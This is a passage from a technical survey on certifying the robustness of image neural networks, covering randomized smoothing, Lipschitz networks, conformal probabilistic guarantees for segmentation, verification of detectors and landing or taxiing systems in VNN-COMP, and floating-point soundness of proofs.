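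Accuracy falls as σ rises because f has to recognise objects through heavier noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues avoided that training by putting a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures, so it can clean each noisy copy before classification. Cohen's theorem applies to the two networks together, so the certificate stays valid even if the diffusion model adds false details, though these may make the vote less accurate. This method raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71% without retraining either network, but every noisy copy now has to pass through two large networks.

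### What an ℓ2 radius covers

An ℓ2 radius is a budget that an attacker can spend in different ways. A radius of 0.5 lets a single value change by 127 colour steps, or 100 values by nearly 13 steps each, or about 16,000 values by one step each. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture equally can move each by only

0.5 / √150,528 = 0.0013

which is a third of a colour step. Brightening the whole picture by one step, which nobody would notice, has an ℓ2 size of 1.52 and is well outside the budget.

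ImageNet results in ℓ2 look much stronger than they are beside the ℓ∞ results on small images, because the ℓ2 radius needed to cover the same change per color value grows with image size. To cover every change of up to 2/255 per color value, a certificate needs an ℓ2 radius of 0.43 on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on ImageNet and 8.7 on a 640 × 640 image for an object detector. Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet images at a radius of 3.0. For Kaulen's competition network, 66% of CIFAR-10 images are certified at 2/255, although CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, compared with ImageNet's 1,000.

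The comparison is not entirely fair to smoothing, because an ℓ∞ proof at 2/255 does not cover a single dead pixel, which can differ from its true value by 100 steps or more. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers a 100-step change in one pixel value. Each certificate covers some changes that the other does not, and which is more useful depends on whether the disturbance is concentrated in a few pixels or spread across the whole image, as with changes in lighting, haze and sensor noise.

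### Why more pixels make it harder

A cleverer analysis of the votes cannot certify a larger ℓ∞ radius, as a very simple classifier shows. Let f label an ImageNet-sized picture "day" if its average pixel value is above some threshold, and "night" otherwise. Noise with σ = 0.25 largely cancels in the average, leaving a standard deviation of 0.25/388, or about a sixth of a colour step. If the picture is a third of a step brighter than the threshold, that is two standard deviations, so f labels 97.7% of the noisy copies "day". The certified ℓ2 radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Darkening every value by slightly more than a third of a step changes the label, so the certificate is exactly right for this classifier. A real network with the same votes may be far more robust, but the two cannot be told apart from the votes alone.

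Other kinds of noise do not help much. In 2020, Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that noise which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier must have a standard deviation proportional to ε√d in almost all of the d pixel values. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so with enough pixels the noise must hide the picture. Aounon Kumar and colleagues showed in the same year that if the noise is drawn independently from the same distribution for each value, the largest ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks as 1/√d.

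These theorems assume that the certificate has to hold for any f with the observed votes. A method that also used f's weights or gradients could escape them, but it would have to analyse the network again. The theorems also don't account for what images look like. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images remain recognisable under more noise. For example, averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise. If neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, the large image can therefore tolerate four times the σ, which quadruples the ℓ2 radius. The large image has 16 times as many values, so √d quadruples too and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Extra resolution therefore doesn't help, and it does harm if the classifier needs the fine detail that the noise destroys.

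### Networks that cannot stretch distances

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its outputs are never further apart than its inputs. For a 1-Lipschitz classifier, a certificate takes one subtraction. If the image moves by an ℓ2 distance r, the list of class scores moves by at most r, and the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·r. The label is therefore safe up to

r = (highest score − second-highest score) / √2

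A lead of 0.71 gives a radius of 0.5. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network, with no noisy copies and no failure probability.

It is hard to make the network 1-Lipschitz without severely weakening it. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is NP-hard. A quicker method multiplies the constants of its layers to get an upper bound, but if each of 20 layers can double a distance, that bound is about a million. Cohen and colleagues describe such bounds as very loose for expressive networks.

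The remedy is to build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Orthogonal matrices meet this condition because they rotate or reflect their input, which preserves ℓ2 distances. The earlier 20-layer example consists entirely of orthogonal matrices, so its Lipschitz bound is exactly 1, even though its interval bounds were far too wide.

Shortcuts, which deep networks rely on, cause a further loss. A residual block outputs x + h(x), and the obvious bound on its constant is 1 plus the constant of h. For h(x) = −x/2, this bound is 1.5, although the block halves every distance. LiResNet, which Kai Hu and colleagues published in 2023, uses linear residual blocks, so x + Wx is multiplication by a single matrix, whose constant can be computed directly. It brought deterministic certificates of this type to ImageNet, with a certified accuracy of about 35% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. That radius is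 about 0.14, or less than a tenth of a colour step per value if the change is spread evenly over the image.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales much further, to ImageNet models with one to two billion parameters. The larger ones have about 14 times as many parameters as VGG-16. An ordinary training step would make the weight matrices non-orthogonal, so the optimiser moves only within the set of orthogonal matrices. The models also replace convolutions, whose Lipschitz constants are hard to control, with sideways shifts of parts of the feature map. These shifts bring each position information from its neighbours, and because they only rearrange numbers, they cannot increase the distance between two feature maps. The activation function is a variant of the absolute value. At radius 1, certified accuracy is up to 8% higher than for earlier Lipschitz models, and training remains stable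 at low numerical precision.

This result suggests that a large parameter count does not by itself prevent certification. The certificate is deterministic, holds for every image in the ball, and applies to the network that produces the answer. But the method only works for networks designed for it from the start. Hyunjik Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs, so nobody can compute a margin certificate directly from a vision transformer. Radius 1 on ImageNet is also small, only two thirds of a colour step per value if spread evenly. SortNet, which holds the record for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, avoids converting between the two norms by limiting stretching in ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2, but its best-known results are for small images.

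### Labelling every pixel

A segmentation network assigns a class to each pixel, such as road, pavement or pedestrian. Certifying its output with smoothing means certifying thousands of votes at once. For a map of 256 × 512 labels, a 0.1% chance of error at each pixel allows up to 131 expected errors, so the separate certificates give no useful guarantee for the whole map.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, correct for the number of pixels and let the method abstain where the vote is unstable. The method certifies a pixel if its leading class has at least a fixed share τ of the votes. All certified pixels have the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 at σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75. Abstentions are expected at the edge of an object, where noise easily changes the label. A later method by Alaa Anani and colleagues abstains less often.

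Lipschitz networks are an alternative here too. In slides on this approach, ANITI (2026), a French AI institute, asks how far pixel accuracy in segmentation can fall under noise of norm 0.25. A 1-Lipschitz network makes this simple to bound because the noise norm limits the combined change in scores across all pixels. To flip a pixel whose correct class leads by m, the scores at that pixel must move by at least m/√2. The squares of these movements, summed over all pixels, cannot exceed 0.25² = 0.0625. If every pixel has a lead of 0.01, each flip adds at least 0.00005 to that sum, so at most 1,250 pixels can flip, or 0.3% of a 640 × 640 map. The bound needs no correction for the number of pixels, although real leads vary and the pixels with the smallest leads would flip first.

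### Guarantees from random samples

Taylor Johnson's group, which develops the verifier NNV, takes a different approach to segmentation. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal inference, a statistical technique that computes a limit for the next measurement from a sorted list of past ones.

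The basic version works as follows:

1. Choose an image and a set of permitted changes, and a probability distribution over that set, such as the uniform distribution.
2. Draw some altered images, run the network, and record the average and the typical spread of every output score.
3. Draw m new altered images. For each, find the output that strays furthest from its average relative to its usual spread, and record that one number.
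4. Sort the m numbers and take the k-th smallest as the limit.
5. Convert the limit into an interval for every output. A pixel counts as robust if its original class has a lower bound above the upper bounds of all other classes.

Step 3 keeps only the worst output of each run, so one number covers all the outputs at once, even the 8.3 million scores that a network produces for an image from CamVid, a driving dataset. The method therefore avoids the correction for many pixels that smoothing needs.

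Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, a follow-up, use m = 8,000 and k = 7,999 for most of their experiments. The resulting guarantee is

Pr[ Pr[ every pixel counted as robust keeps its label ] ≥ 0.999 ] ≥ 0.997

The inner probability is over a new altered image from the chosen distribution, and the outer one is over the 8,000 calibration samples, which could be unrepresentative by chance. If more than 0.1% of altered images exceeded the limit, we would expect more than eight such images among the 8,000. The method allows only one, and the chance of seeing one or none when the average is eight is 0.3%, which gives the outer probability of 0.997. With 200,000 samples and k = 199,998, the inner and outer probabilities rise to 0.9999 and 0.999999.

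Bounding each output separately with an interval gives a box, which fits the true set of outputs poorly. The original paper therefore trains a small ReLU network to imitate the large one, computes the small network's possible outputs with ordinary verification, and uses conformal inference only for the difference between the two networks. This method fails when too many pixels may change, because the small network becomes too hard to verify. The follow-up instead takes the convex hull of 4,000 sampled outputs and bounds how far new outputs fall outside it, which works even when every pixel may change.

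| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Image | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | UNet1 | 14.8 million | 512 × 512, grey | 5.6 minutes |
| Retina scans (OCTA-500) | UNet2 | 5.5 million | 304 × 304, grey | 9.8 minutes |
| Driving (CamVid) | BiSeNet | 12.5 million | 720 × 960, colour | 18.3 minutes |
| Driving (Cityscapes) | HRNetV2 | 65.9 million | 1024 × 2048, colour | 3.5 minutes |

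(The Cityscapes test uses the basic box method and guarantees 0.99 instead of 0.999.)

On the first three of these networks, α,β-CROWN and NNV's deterministic methods ran out of memory on the same machine, which had a 48 GB GPU. The networks and images are production size, and one task is a real driving task. If the guarantee were as strong as a proof, it would close most of the gap to production models.

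### What random samples miss

The inner probability leaves out up to one altered image in a thousand, and adversarial examples can easily be among those left out. Suppose every value of an ImageNet picture can change by up to ε, and the day-and-night classifier's label flips when the average falls by ε/2. An attacker can flip it by darkening every value by ε. Under uniform random changes, the increases and decreases nearly cancel, so the average typically moves by about ε/670, and a flip would take a change of more than 300 standard deviations. No feasible number of samples would include one, so the conformal method would report the label as robust, and its probability statement would be true despite the attack.

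The same effect distorts the comparison with smoothing. The table shows the share of pixels that each method failed to certify for HRNetV2 on Cityscapes, as reported by Hashemi and colleagues. (They attribute the first set of results to Fiacchini and Alamo, apparently by mistake.)

| ℓ2 radius | Fischer and colleagues | Anani and colleagues | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
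| 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.41 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

The smoothing figures cover the worst image in the ball, while the conformal figures are for images drawn uniformly from it, so they are not directly comparable, even though the conformal method seems to be about a hundred times better or more in most rows. A full-size Cityscapes image has 6.3 million values, so at radius 0.82 a random draw moves each value by about a twelfth of a colour step, which is unlikely to change many labels. The conformal figure also hardly rises when the radius grows fivefold, which suggests that the random changes have almost no effect at any of these radii.

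Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a uniform distribution. They propose to replace this assumption later with robust conformal inference, which tolerates some difference between the sampled distribution and the real one. That would help if, for example, a real camera's noise is not quite uniform. A modest tolerance would not cover an attacker who always picks the same worst image, because that distribution is as far from uniform as possible.

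The looseness of the intervals matters less. In one CamVid test, about three of a million further runs fell outside the computed intervals, when the guarantee permitted a thousand, and the observed outputs filled 53% of the intervals' total width. Only one image was tested this thoroughly, because a million runs take a lot of computation. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, the documentation for NNV's conformal mode, also lists the need to repeat the calibration for every image as a limitation, so a certificate for one street scene does not carry over to the next.

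Other researchers calibrate on a set of real photographs instead of altered versions of a single photograph. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* (2026) treats segmentation networks as black boxes and adjusts their output to keep the average error below a chosen level. This is closer to what a car maker wants to know, because it covers error across scenes rather than the effect of tiny changes to one scene. But it depends on new scenes resembling the calibration data, and the error control weakens when the dataset changes.

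Such a guarantee can also be valid but useless. To outline a tumour with 90% certainty, a common method widens the predicted outline by a margin that would have covered enough of the tumour in 90% of past scans. If the network sometimes misses a second tumour on the other side of the brain, the margin may have to be so wide that the outline takes in most of the brain. *Beyond morphological dilation* (2026) calls this the difference between formal and operational coverage, and removes the problem on one brain tumour dataset by treating inaccurate edges and missed tumours separately.

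### Whether this is verification

Cordeiro and colleagues write the general form of a specification as a statement that begins "for every x", so it must hold for every input it covers. Lipschitz certificates meet this standard. Smoothing certificates meet it for the voting classifier, with a small chance of being wrong because the noisy samples were misleading. Conformal guarantees over random perturbations don't meet it, so VeriVITAL lists them as statistical and NNV's star-set results as worst-case.

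The failure probability is smoothing's least serious weakness, though critics often raise it first. If all 100,000 copies agree, lowering the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius by only about 5%, from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

A more serious problem is that smoothing certifies a different classifier. Cohen and colleagues say that the smoothed classifier is not itself a neural network, and VeriVITAL's documentation objects that the certificate applies to the original network only when the noise level σ is zero, which makes the radius zero too. A company could deploy the smoothed classifier, which labels an image by a vote over noisy copies of it. On ImageNet, a vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of the test images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on only 1%, but at the same speed it would have taken about 15 seconds per image.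 An attacker can also push an image towards a tied vote without leaving the certified radius, so that the classifier abstains instead of giving a wrong label. In a braking system, abstaining on an image of a pedestrian may be no safer than mislabelling it.

The guarantee from a conformal method depends on the chosen distribution of disturbances. If the disturbance is random, as with electronic noise in a sensor, the method gives a meaningful guarantee about the network actually in use, which no other method does at this scale. Even then, 99.9% is low for a camera. At 30 frames a second, it allows the label to change in about one frame every 33 seconds. Against an adversary, or a rare pattern missing from the distribution, the guarantee offers little more than a large random test.

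VNN-COMP has no separate answer for probabilistic guarantees, so a "proven" scores the same whether it rests on a proof or on samples. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues listed a conformal mode among NNV's methods and noted that it gives only probabilistic guarantees. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues listed one for both NNV and its successor, n2v. A separate category that required tools to state their distribution and both probabilities would let these methods compete on networks such as HRNetV2 without counting sample-based results as proofs.

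## Case studies of perception systems

Hashemi and colleagues certified street-scene networks of production size, but their guarantees rest on random samples. Engineers who want an actual proof about an object detector, a traffic-sign reader or a landing aid work with much smaller networks. They also have to decide what to prove, which is harder for these tasks than for image classification.

### The specification problem

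Researchers have no formula over pixel values that defines "this image contains a pedestrian". If they did, the formula could replace the network. They instead verify local robustness around single labelled photographs.

The regions around those photographs are tiny compared with the changes a camera records. When a pedestrian in a yellow jacket takes half a step across a grey road, pixels along the jacket's edge turn from yellow to grey or back, which can change a colour value by more than 100 on the 0–255 scale. A region of radius 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 8, so the region around one video frame usually does not contain the next frame.

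A network can also make many more errors outside these regions without any attacker. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara trained the traffic-sign networks in VNN-COMP on German photographs, then tested them on Belgian and Chinese signs from the same classes. According to Ladner and colleagues' report, the largest network's accuracy fell from 96.45% on German signs to 88.17% on Belgian signs and 81.50% on Chinese signs. No one could have predicted this drop from robustness proofs around the German photographs.

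A specification can avoid relying on chosen photographs by covering all pairs of similar images. Cordeiro and colleagues call such specifications hyper-properties. Global robustness, for example, requires similar outputs for any two similar inputs, and a newer variant allows exceptions close to a decision boundary. The verifier then has to analyze two copies of the network at once and cover every possible image, including random noise. A proof of global robustness would not show that the network performs well, because a network that never reports a pedestrian also satisfies the property.

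### From a class label to a box

A detector returns a list of candidate boxes. Each has four coordinates, class scores, and an objectness score, which estimates the probability that the box contains an object. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of a YOLOX detector for sonar images, uses a simple robustness property. For every change within ε, a given box must keep its class c and an objectness o of at least some threshold ξ:

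for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε: o(x) ≥ ξ and class(x) = c

This adds only one condition to ordinary classification, but it allows the box to slide off the object. To prevent that, a property also has to limit where the box goes. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If boxes of area 6 and 9 share an area of 1, their IoU is 1/(6 + 9 − 1) = 1/14. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1.

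Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, add this condition for a network that finds runways. (Noémie Cohen works at Airbus and is not the Cohen of randomized smoothing.) They require that the predicted box keep an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box:

min IoU(b(x), b_true) ≥ 0.5, over all permitted x

Existing tools can bound each coordinate of b(x), but the IoU is nonlinear because it multiplies and divides these coordinates, and interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on it. Suppose the true box is a 10 × 10 square and a verifier has shown only that each edge of the predicted box is off by at most 1. The predicted box then has an area between 64 and 144, and its overlap with the true box is between 64 and 100. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest overlap with the largest area and gets 64/(100 + 144 − 64) = 0.36, which fails the test. But no box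 has both that overlap and that area, and the worst possible box is an 8 × 8 square inside the true one, with an IoU of 0.64.

Noémie Cohen and colleagues compute this worst case exactly. The IoU rises whenever one coordinate moves towards its true value, whatever the other three are, so the minimum occurs when every coordinate is at one end of its range. That leaves 16 combinations to check, which takes almost no time compared with bounding the network. With the same network and the same coordinate bounds, the exact calculation raised the share of boxes proven stable from 25.0% to 97.2% on runway images with slight noise.

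All of this assumes that the box to check is already known. Detectors often propose several boxes for one object, and a final step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes all boxes that overlap it by more than a set IoU, and repeats this with the boxes that remain.

Suppression can turn a harmless change into a missed object. Suppose all boxes have equal height and the true object spans 0 to 10 from left to right. Box A spans 0 to 11 with a score of 0.80, and box B spans 4 to 13 with a score of 0.78. A's IoU with the object is 0.91, B's is only 0.46, and the two boxes have an IoU of 0.54 with each other. With a limit of 0.5, suppression keeps A and deletes B. If a small change to the image raises only B's score, to 0.81, suppression keeps B and deletes A, so the only surviving box fails the overlap test. A proof that A always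 has a good position and a high score would still be valid, but it would not rule out this failure.

A property of the final output therefore has to compare boxes with one another. The small YOLO network in VNN-COMP proposes five boxes in each of 13 × 13 cells, which gives 845 boxes and 356,590 pairs. To rule out false alarms, the property must also require that no other box scores above the threshold. Noémie Cohen and colleagues use a network that returns a single box, and they leave non-maximum suppression and YOLO to future work.

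Suppression is ordinary program code that runs after the network. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the whole component as u(f(e(x))), where e prepares the input, f is the network and u interprets its output. They divide a complete proof into three steps:

1. The network f has some property.
2. Any network with that property gives correct results once it is combined with e and u.
3. Any component that gives those results keeps the larger program safe.

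The second step is sometimes easy. If e shrinks a camera image by averaging neighbouring pixels, and no camera pixel changes by more than ε, then no pixel of the smaller image does either. A proof for the small image therefore also holds for the camera image. The second step is much harder for a detector, because u includes suppression.

### Detectors and sign readers in VNN-COMP

The table lists the 2026 benchmarks closest to perception in vehicles, aircraft and robots, with the results of the best tool on each.

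| Benchmark | Inputs | Instances | Proven | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO detector | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign detector (cctsdb_yolo) | 2 | 39 | 11 | 28 |
| Collins Aerospace | about 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| MetaRoom (camera motion) | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
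| Distance to a vehicle (cGAN) | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |

The YOLO benchmark is the most like an ordinary detector. It uses a YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone and 52 × 52 pixel images. To prove an instance, a verifier must show that at least one box keeps detecting the right object with a score above a threshold. α,β-CROWN proved 66 instances, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT 64 each, and PyRAT 50. SuperSimple proved only eight, which suggests that most instances need a search, although it also ran without a GPU.

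Several choices made these proofs easier. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, trained the network against attacks and added an ℓ1 penalty to the loss, which usually pushes many values to zero. The property covers the raw output and leaves out suppression. It also ignores false alarms, so a detector that reported a pedestrian in every box of every image would pass on any photograph of a pedestrian. The 66 proofs show that tools can handle this kind of output, but they don't show how robust a useful detector is, because the competition report gives neither the radius nor the detector's accuracy.

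Four tools solved every instance of cctsdb_yolo, a traffic-sign detector with about 100,000 parameters. Only two of its input numbers matter, so splitting the input works well. The organisers had not received a description of this benchmark or of the Collins Aerospace one when they published the results, and it is unclear what the two numbers represent.

The Collins Aerospace benchmark has by far the most inputs in the competition. Four tools settled all six instances, each within the hour allowed, but every answer was a counterexample. The competition therefore produced no proof that a property holds at this resolution. Finding a counterexample requires no bounds, and n2v found all six even though it proved none of the CIFAR-100 instances. The six violations could mean that the network is fragile or that the permitted changes are too large.

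The binarized traffic-sign classifiers have no robustness proofs either. Eraşcu and Postovan built them for cars with little computing power and restricted nearly all weights to +1 or −1. They chose three test photographs for each of three networks and tested each photograph at five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, evidently in colour steps), which gave 45 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one.

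These 45 instances provide less evidence than 45 separate photographs would, because a counterexample at radius 3 is also a counterexample at 5, 10 and 15. If each of the nine photographs were robust at radius 1 but had a counterexample at radius 3, there would be exactly 36 violations, though other patterns could produce the same total.

The sign function, which turns every number into +1 or −1, makes these networks difficult both to attack and to prove robust. It is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero, so its gradient gives PGD no direction to follow. That may be why the tools differ so much in the number of counterexamples they found. The jump also makes relaxations loose. If a neuron's input lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a ReLU outputs at most 0.01, but the bounds allow a sign neuron any output from −1 to 1. A smaller radius reduces the error for ReLUs, but for sign neurons it helps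 only if it stops some of them from switching between −1 and +1.

### Finding a runway

The Airbus study of runway detection covers one task in more detail. The company Daedalean proposed a landing aid with two stages. A detector draws a box around the runway in a high-resolution image, and a second network finds the runway's four corners in the part of the image around that box. A computer can then work out the aircraft's position from the corners.

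Noémie Cohen and colleagues, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, verified a stand-in for the first stage. Their network takes 256 × 256 colour images and has three convolutional and three fully connected layers, whose sizes imply about 17 million parameters and 918,000 ReLUs. With more inputs than VGG-16, it is one of the larger perception networks with published proofs. The test set is 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport, seen in clear weather from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away.

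The table gives the share of boxes that CROWN and the exact IoU calculation proved stable. The colour steps assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Change | Size | In colour steps | Proven stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in every pixel value | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 97.2% |
| | 0.0006 | 0.15 | 75.0% |
| | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 27.8% |
| Brightness of the whole image | 0.004 | 1.0 | 94.4% |
| | 0.006 | 1.5 | 86.1% |
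| | 0.008 | 2.0 | 66.7% |

The noise is too weak for an 8-bit camera to record. CROWN can handle the brightness changes, which are about ten times larger, because they move all pixels together. Independent noise of size ε can move CROWN's linear bound on a box coordinate by ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|), where a₁ to aₙ are the pixel coefficients. A brightness change of the same size can move the bound by only ε|a₁ + … + aₙ|, which is smaller because positive and negative coefficients largely cancel.

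CROWN does not split cases, so the boxes it failed to prove stable may still be stable. With plain interval bounds, the method proved no boxes. The percentages for noise and brightness are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests that four of the 40 images were not counted, perhaps because the network had already missed the runway. With so few images, even a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of 8% on similar views of the same airport, and it would not show how the network performs in fog, in snow or on another runway.

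The detector was least stable when the aircraft was far away. At a brightness change of 0.002, or half a colour step, the guaranteed IoU on one distant image was only 0.34. This is partly because the same shift lowers the IoU of a small box more than that of a large one. The true boxes cover between 70 and 706 pixels. Moving a 10 × 7 box by two pixels in both directions reduces its IoU with the original to 0.40, while the same move leaves a 32 × 22 box with an IoU of 0.74. A fixed threshold therefore requires more precision when the aircraft is far away, where the pilot also has more time to correct an error. Noémie Cohen and colleagues do not specify the distance at which the detector should be stable or the threshold it should meet.

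The Airbus team also compares its results with those of Panagiotis Kouvaros and colleagues, who verified networks for the second stage in 2023. The first stage was provably stable on every image up to a noise level of 0.0002. For the second stage, the level was 0.00000001, which is 20,000 times smaller and below the rounding step of a 32-bit number for bright pixels. The team takes the smaller level as the limit for the whole system, and calls this way of combining them naive.

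It is naive because the second network receives a crop around the first network's box. If the box moves by one pixel, which the first property allows, the crop moves too, and many of its pixels change by far more than 0.00000001. A valid proof for both stages would have to cover every crop the first stage can produce.

### Moving the camera

MetaRoom replaces arbitrary pixel changes with movements of a robot's camera. Hanjiang Hu of Carnegie Mellon University and four colleagues use dense three-dimensional point clouds of indoor scenes to compute what the camera would record from a slightly different position. Their networks have four or six convolutional layers and sort images of 32 × 56 pixels into 20 classes. The camera moves by about 0.01 mm along one axis or turns by about 0.00025 degrees around another.

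Each camera movement has only one dimension, but the competition version doesn't use this fact. The team computes the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement, and the specification lets all 5,376 values vary independently between these limits. The resulting box contains every image from the movement and a huge number that no movement could produce. The six counterexamples may be among those impossible images, so they don't prove that the networks fail when the camera moves. The 93 proofs cover the whole box, so they are valid for the real movement.

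The movements are extremely small. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view, one pixel covers about one degree, and the rotation shifts the picture by roughly 1/4,000 of a pixel. Larger movements are a problem because edges cross pixels. A pixel that changes from a dark door frame to a white wall gets a wide interval, and with enough such pixels the box includes images that don't show any recognizable scene.

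A verifier could cover a larger movement by splitting it into small intervals and verifying each one. One degree of rotation would take 2,000 intervals of 0.0005 degrees, which is feasible if each proof takes seconds. But a real camera can move along three axes and rotate around three, and splitting each of these six movements into 2,000 intervals would produce 6.4 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

### Putting an image generator first

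A generative model can describe realistic change with only a few numbers. The competition's taxiing benchmark takes its controller from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, by Sydney Katz and colleagues (Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex). The controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera image. To verify it, the researchers put an image generator G in front of the controller c and treat the two as a single network:

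c(G(p, θ, z₁, z₂))

Here p is the aircraft's distance from the centre line and θ is the error in its heading. The latent variables z₁ and z₂ stand for changes in the surroundings, and both range from −0.8 to 0.8. The pixels are now values inside the network, so they can vary only in ways the generator can produce. Four inputs are few enough for a verifier to split their ranges, as with the lattice networks. Nine tools solved all 60 instances, although one of them, SobolBox, only samples inputs.

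Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak, who turned this network into a benchmark, ask whether its output stays close to a linear formula within a small region of inputs x:

Ax + b + U_lb ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U_ub

U_lb and U_ub are the permitted errors. Where the property holds, an engineer can replace the network with the formula and these error limits when calculating the aircraft's path. The proof is a step towards showing that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, but is not enough to show it alone. In Cordeiro and colleagues' scheme, the rest is part of the proof about the larger program.

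The generator is the weak point because, without extra margin, the proof covers a real camera image only if the generator can produce it. Suppose every real image lies within a distance d of a generated one for the same position, and the controller's output changes by at most L times the change in its input. The command for the real image then differs from a verified one by at most L·d, so a proof with that much margin would also cover the real image. But proving a value for d requires a formal definition of all the images a camera might record, so the specification problem has moved from the network to the generator. Test photographs can reveal particular gaps, such as puddles the generator can't draw, but can't rule out others.

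In the cGAN benchmark, a generator produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network's estimate of that distance has to match the request. The best two tools found violations in 12 of the 21 instances. A violation could mean that the second network's estimate was wrong or that the generator placed the vehicle at the wrong distance. The combined network's output doesn't distinguish these cases, so someone has to look at the image.

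A generator is easier to check if the change it imitates has an exact formula, which rain on a taxiway lacks. The developers of Marabou, another verifier, placed a generator that slants handwritten digits in front of an MNIST classifier. Anyone can calculate the slanted image and compare it with the generated one. Six tools solved all 72 instances of this benchmark, proving 64 and finding violations in the other 8.

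### What industry and regulators ask for

Aircraft manufacturers have a practical reason to want proofs because they need approval from certification authorities. In the competition report, Collins Aerospace explains that safety-critical functions require high-assurance design and verification methods. It considers correctness and robustness checks crucial for showing that a network has no unintended functions, and cites *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, its April 2023 report with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

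A second Collins benchmark better shows which properties the company wants to verify. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Some properties require robustness when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%. Others require the estimate to respond monotonically to a shift in the readings, or to stay within an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges. Seven tools solved all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding violations in 17. These networks have only 400 to 800 inputs, and engineers know what each reading means. Only robustness transfers directly to camera images, since there is no reason to expect a runway to become steadily more likely as one pixel gets brighter.

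Airbus treats stability under plausible image changes as a minimum for some confidence in a landing system. The changes it allows in noise, brightness and contrast are meant to reflect what experts consider plausible, but the proofs cover noise only up to a fifth of a colour step.

The car industry has the same problem with larger images. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Eramo, Fanni and colleagues (2022) describe an electronic rear-view mirror planned by Abinsula, an Italian technology company. Four cameras record images of 1920 × 1080 pixels at up to 60 frames per second, and a network analyses them to warn the driver. Each image has 6.2 million input numbers, 767 times as many as the YOLO benchmark. The researchers say that ISO 26262, which covers the functional safety of vehicle electronics, and ISO 16505, which covers camera systems that replace mirrors, help the industry address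 safety systematically. They do not derive a formal property for the network to satisfy from either standard.

Eramo and colleagues preferred a version of the YOLO detector with 109 convolutional layers. The VNN-COMP 2021 benchmarks had 11, so the team concluded that verifiers were far from ready. In 2026, the larger CIFAR-100 network had 19. *ROSAR* (2024), which uses YOLOX, also considers verification infeasible in most cases for detectors of realistic size, and presents attacks as a more efficient but incomplete alternative.

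For the mirror, Eramo and colleagues planned to extend the verifiers, shrink the network by removing connections or storing its numbers less precisely, or verify only its most important parts. Shrinking helps only if Abinsula installs the smaller network, because a proof about one network does not apply to another. If the company verifies only a part, it has to show that the proof covers every input that part receives from the rest of the network.

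## Whether a proof holds for the deployed program

Even if a company installs exactly the network it verified, the proof may not hold for the program that runs in the car. Verifiers analyse a mathematical function over real numbers of unlimited precision, but the car's program only approximates that function. The verifier is also a large program and may contain bugs. Researchers have tested proofs for both problems and found that some fail.

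### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. A 64-bit number has 53 of them, enough for every whole number up to 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion. Just above that, only every second whole number has a representation, so a computer that adds 1 to 2⁵³ has to round, and the usual rule takes it back to 2⁵³. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use such sums to show that the order of addition matters:

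(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Numbers this large are rare in neural networks, but most networks run in shorter formats, where the same thing happens much sooner.

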